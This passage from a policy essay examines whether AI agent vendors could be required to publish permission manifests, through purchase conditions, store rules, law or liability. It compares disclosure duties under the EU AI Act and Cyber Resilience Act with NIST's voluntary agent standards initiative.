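Economic theory is fairly optimistic about voluntary publication, but only under conditions that the market for agents doesn't meet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that if buyers can verify a disclosure and assume the worst about silence, the sellers with the best products will disclose first. The next best then have to follow, until only the worst are silent. Buyers of agents can't easily verify a manifest, and most don't treat a missing one as a warning.

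For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and the companies behind only 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

Store rules can work quickly, and Apple and OpenAI already impose some. But each store's rules mostly suit its own host, so a vendor could end up writing a different file for each store.

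The evidence better supports making the manifest a condition of purchase. The buyers are organizations with administrators and software to read the manifest, and they can require it in the contract. If the vendor then publishes the same file for everyone, small customers benefit too. A government can also drop such a condition as easily as it adopts one. From 2022, the White House budget office required agencies to get signed statements about secure development from their software suppliers. In January 2026, it withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

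A law requiring vendors to publish what their agents need would reach those that no store or large buyer can influence. But the vocabulary for these declarations still changes every few months, so a statute is the wrong place to define it. A legislature could instead require a complete declaration and leave the format to a technical standard.

### Liability for false declarations

Liability can support any of these options, and existing law already provides some. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with the maker of Brightest Flashlight, an Android app that sent users' locations to advertising networks without mentioning this in its privacy policy. The settlement required the company to delete the data and properly explain its practices, but didn't include a fine.

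Because Android enforces permissions, the app had to declare the location permission, and people had downloaded it tens of millions of times. The manifest listed the access correctly but not what the company did with it. Liability covered that use, which a permission list can't express.

Penalties for omissions have a side effect, however. Suppose a vendor isn't sure whether its agent will ever need the clipboard. Let $p$ be the chance that leaving it out turns out to be a false declaration, $F$ the penalty and $c$ the sales that the extra line would cost. The vendor will add the line whenever

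$$pF > c.$$

If buyers ignore long lists, $c$ is close to zero and vendors are safest requesting everything. Stricter penalties would make this worse. Liability therefore needs to be paired with something that discourages vendors from adding extra lines, such as Google's comparisons with similar apps or administrators who reject broad requests. It would also help to punish only omissions that the vendor knew about or could have found with an ordinary test, so that an honest mistake doesn't ruin a small company.

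The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can consider how the manufacturer presented the product, which could presumably include a false manifest. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. If the library upgrader leaked a company's code, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

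### What EU law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor its Cyber Resilience Act requires a permission manifest. Both require documents that could contain much of the same information:

| Rule | Relevant content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software | Authorities |
| AI Act, instructions for high-risk systems | Purpose, limitations, human oversight and logging | Organizations that use the system |
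| AI Act, public database | A short description of the data and inputs the system uses | Mostly the public |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | How the model can interact with outside software | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A list of the product's software components | Authorities on request; users if the manufacturer chooses |

The AI Act's strictest documentation rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The library upgrader isn't one of them. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them, in most cases until December 2027.

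The Act would require the provider of a high-risk agent to explain in its technical file how the agent interacts with external software. A careful provider might list every host and credential there, but the Act doesn't require that much detail or a format that a sandbox could enforce. The provider also keeps the file for authorities instead of publishing it.

The public database is closer to a manifest, because the Act calls for machine-readable information. Yet the entry on data is only a "basic and concise description", so it might show that an agent uses job applications but not that it can also send email.

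The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover the model's developer. The developer can disclose that a model can call tools but can't know which tools another company will connect to it. The same model can power one agent with access to a single folder and another with access to a whole company's systems, so the developer's disclosure can't replace a manifest for either agent.

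The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software that people install and that connects to other devices or networks, so it would normally cover the upgrader if a company sold it. Most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began in September 2026. Manufacturers will have to limit a product's attack surface, ship it with secure default settings and process only the data it needs. These duties resemble least privilege, but the Act doesn't tell a manufacturer to publish a list of the permissions its product needs.

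It does require a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components that must include at least the product's direct dependencies. This is the nearest legal precedent for a capability manifest. The list would show that the upgrader contains a particular networking package, which helps when someone finds a flaw in that package, but it wouldn't show which hosts the upgrader contacts. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the list, so a law copying this model would help inspectors more than buyers.

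Both acts punish false statements to authorities. Under the AI Act, a company that gives regulators misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A false manifest on the vendor's own website wouldn't trigger that fine unless the vendor also submitted it to a regulator.

### What NIST has produced

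No US federal law requires a permission manifest for agents, and the main federal project on agent standards is voluntary. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised research, guidelines and other results in the following months.

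Much of the work so far has been questions and answers. In January, before the launch, NIST asked the public how to secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor their access. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), asked how companies might identify agents and what metadata is essential. A capability manifest could be one answer.

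*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments on the January request. NIST published its own overview in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that security worries were holding back the use of agents. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help people share information and promote standards.

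The August blog post drew on comments about the concept paper. It criticizes several practices that a manifest could expose, such as giving an agent the user's password or a key that never expires. It recommends existing identity standards and promises more guidance, but doesn't propose a manifest format. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27.

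In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until December 18. The announcement doesn't present the catalog as part of the initiative. A common set of names for attacks would help people discuss what a manifest should prevent, but it wouldn't provide a vocabulary for permissions.

The NIST center that launched the initiative, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says its job is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A federal duty to publish manifests seems unlikely to start there. Pillsbury expects that NIST's agent standards may instead influence procurement requirements and financial supervision, so a US vendor may first have to supply a manifest because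 a bank or government agency won't buy its agent without one.
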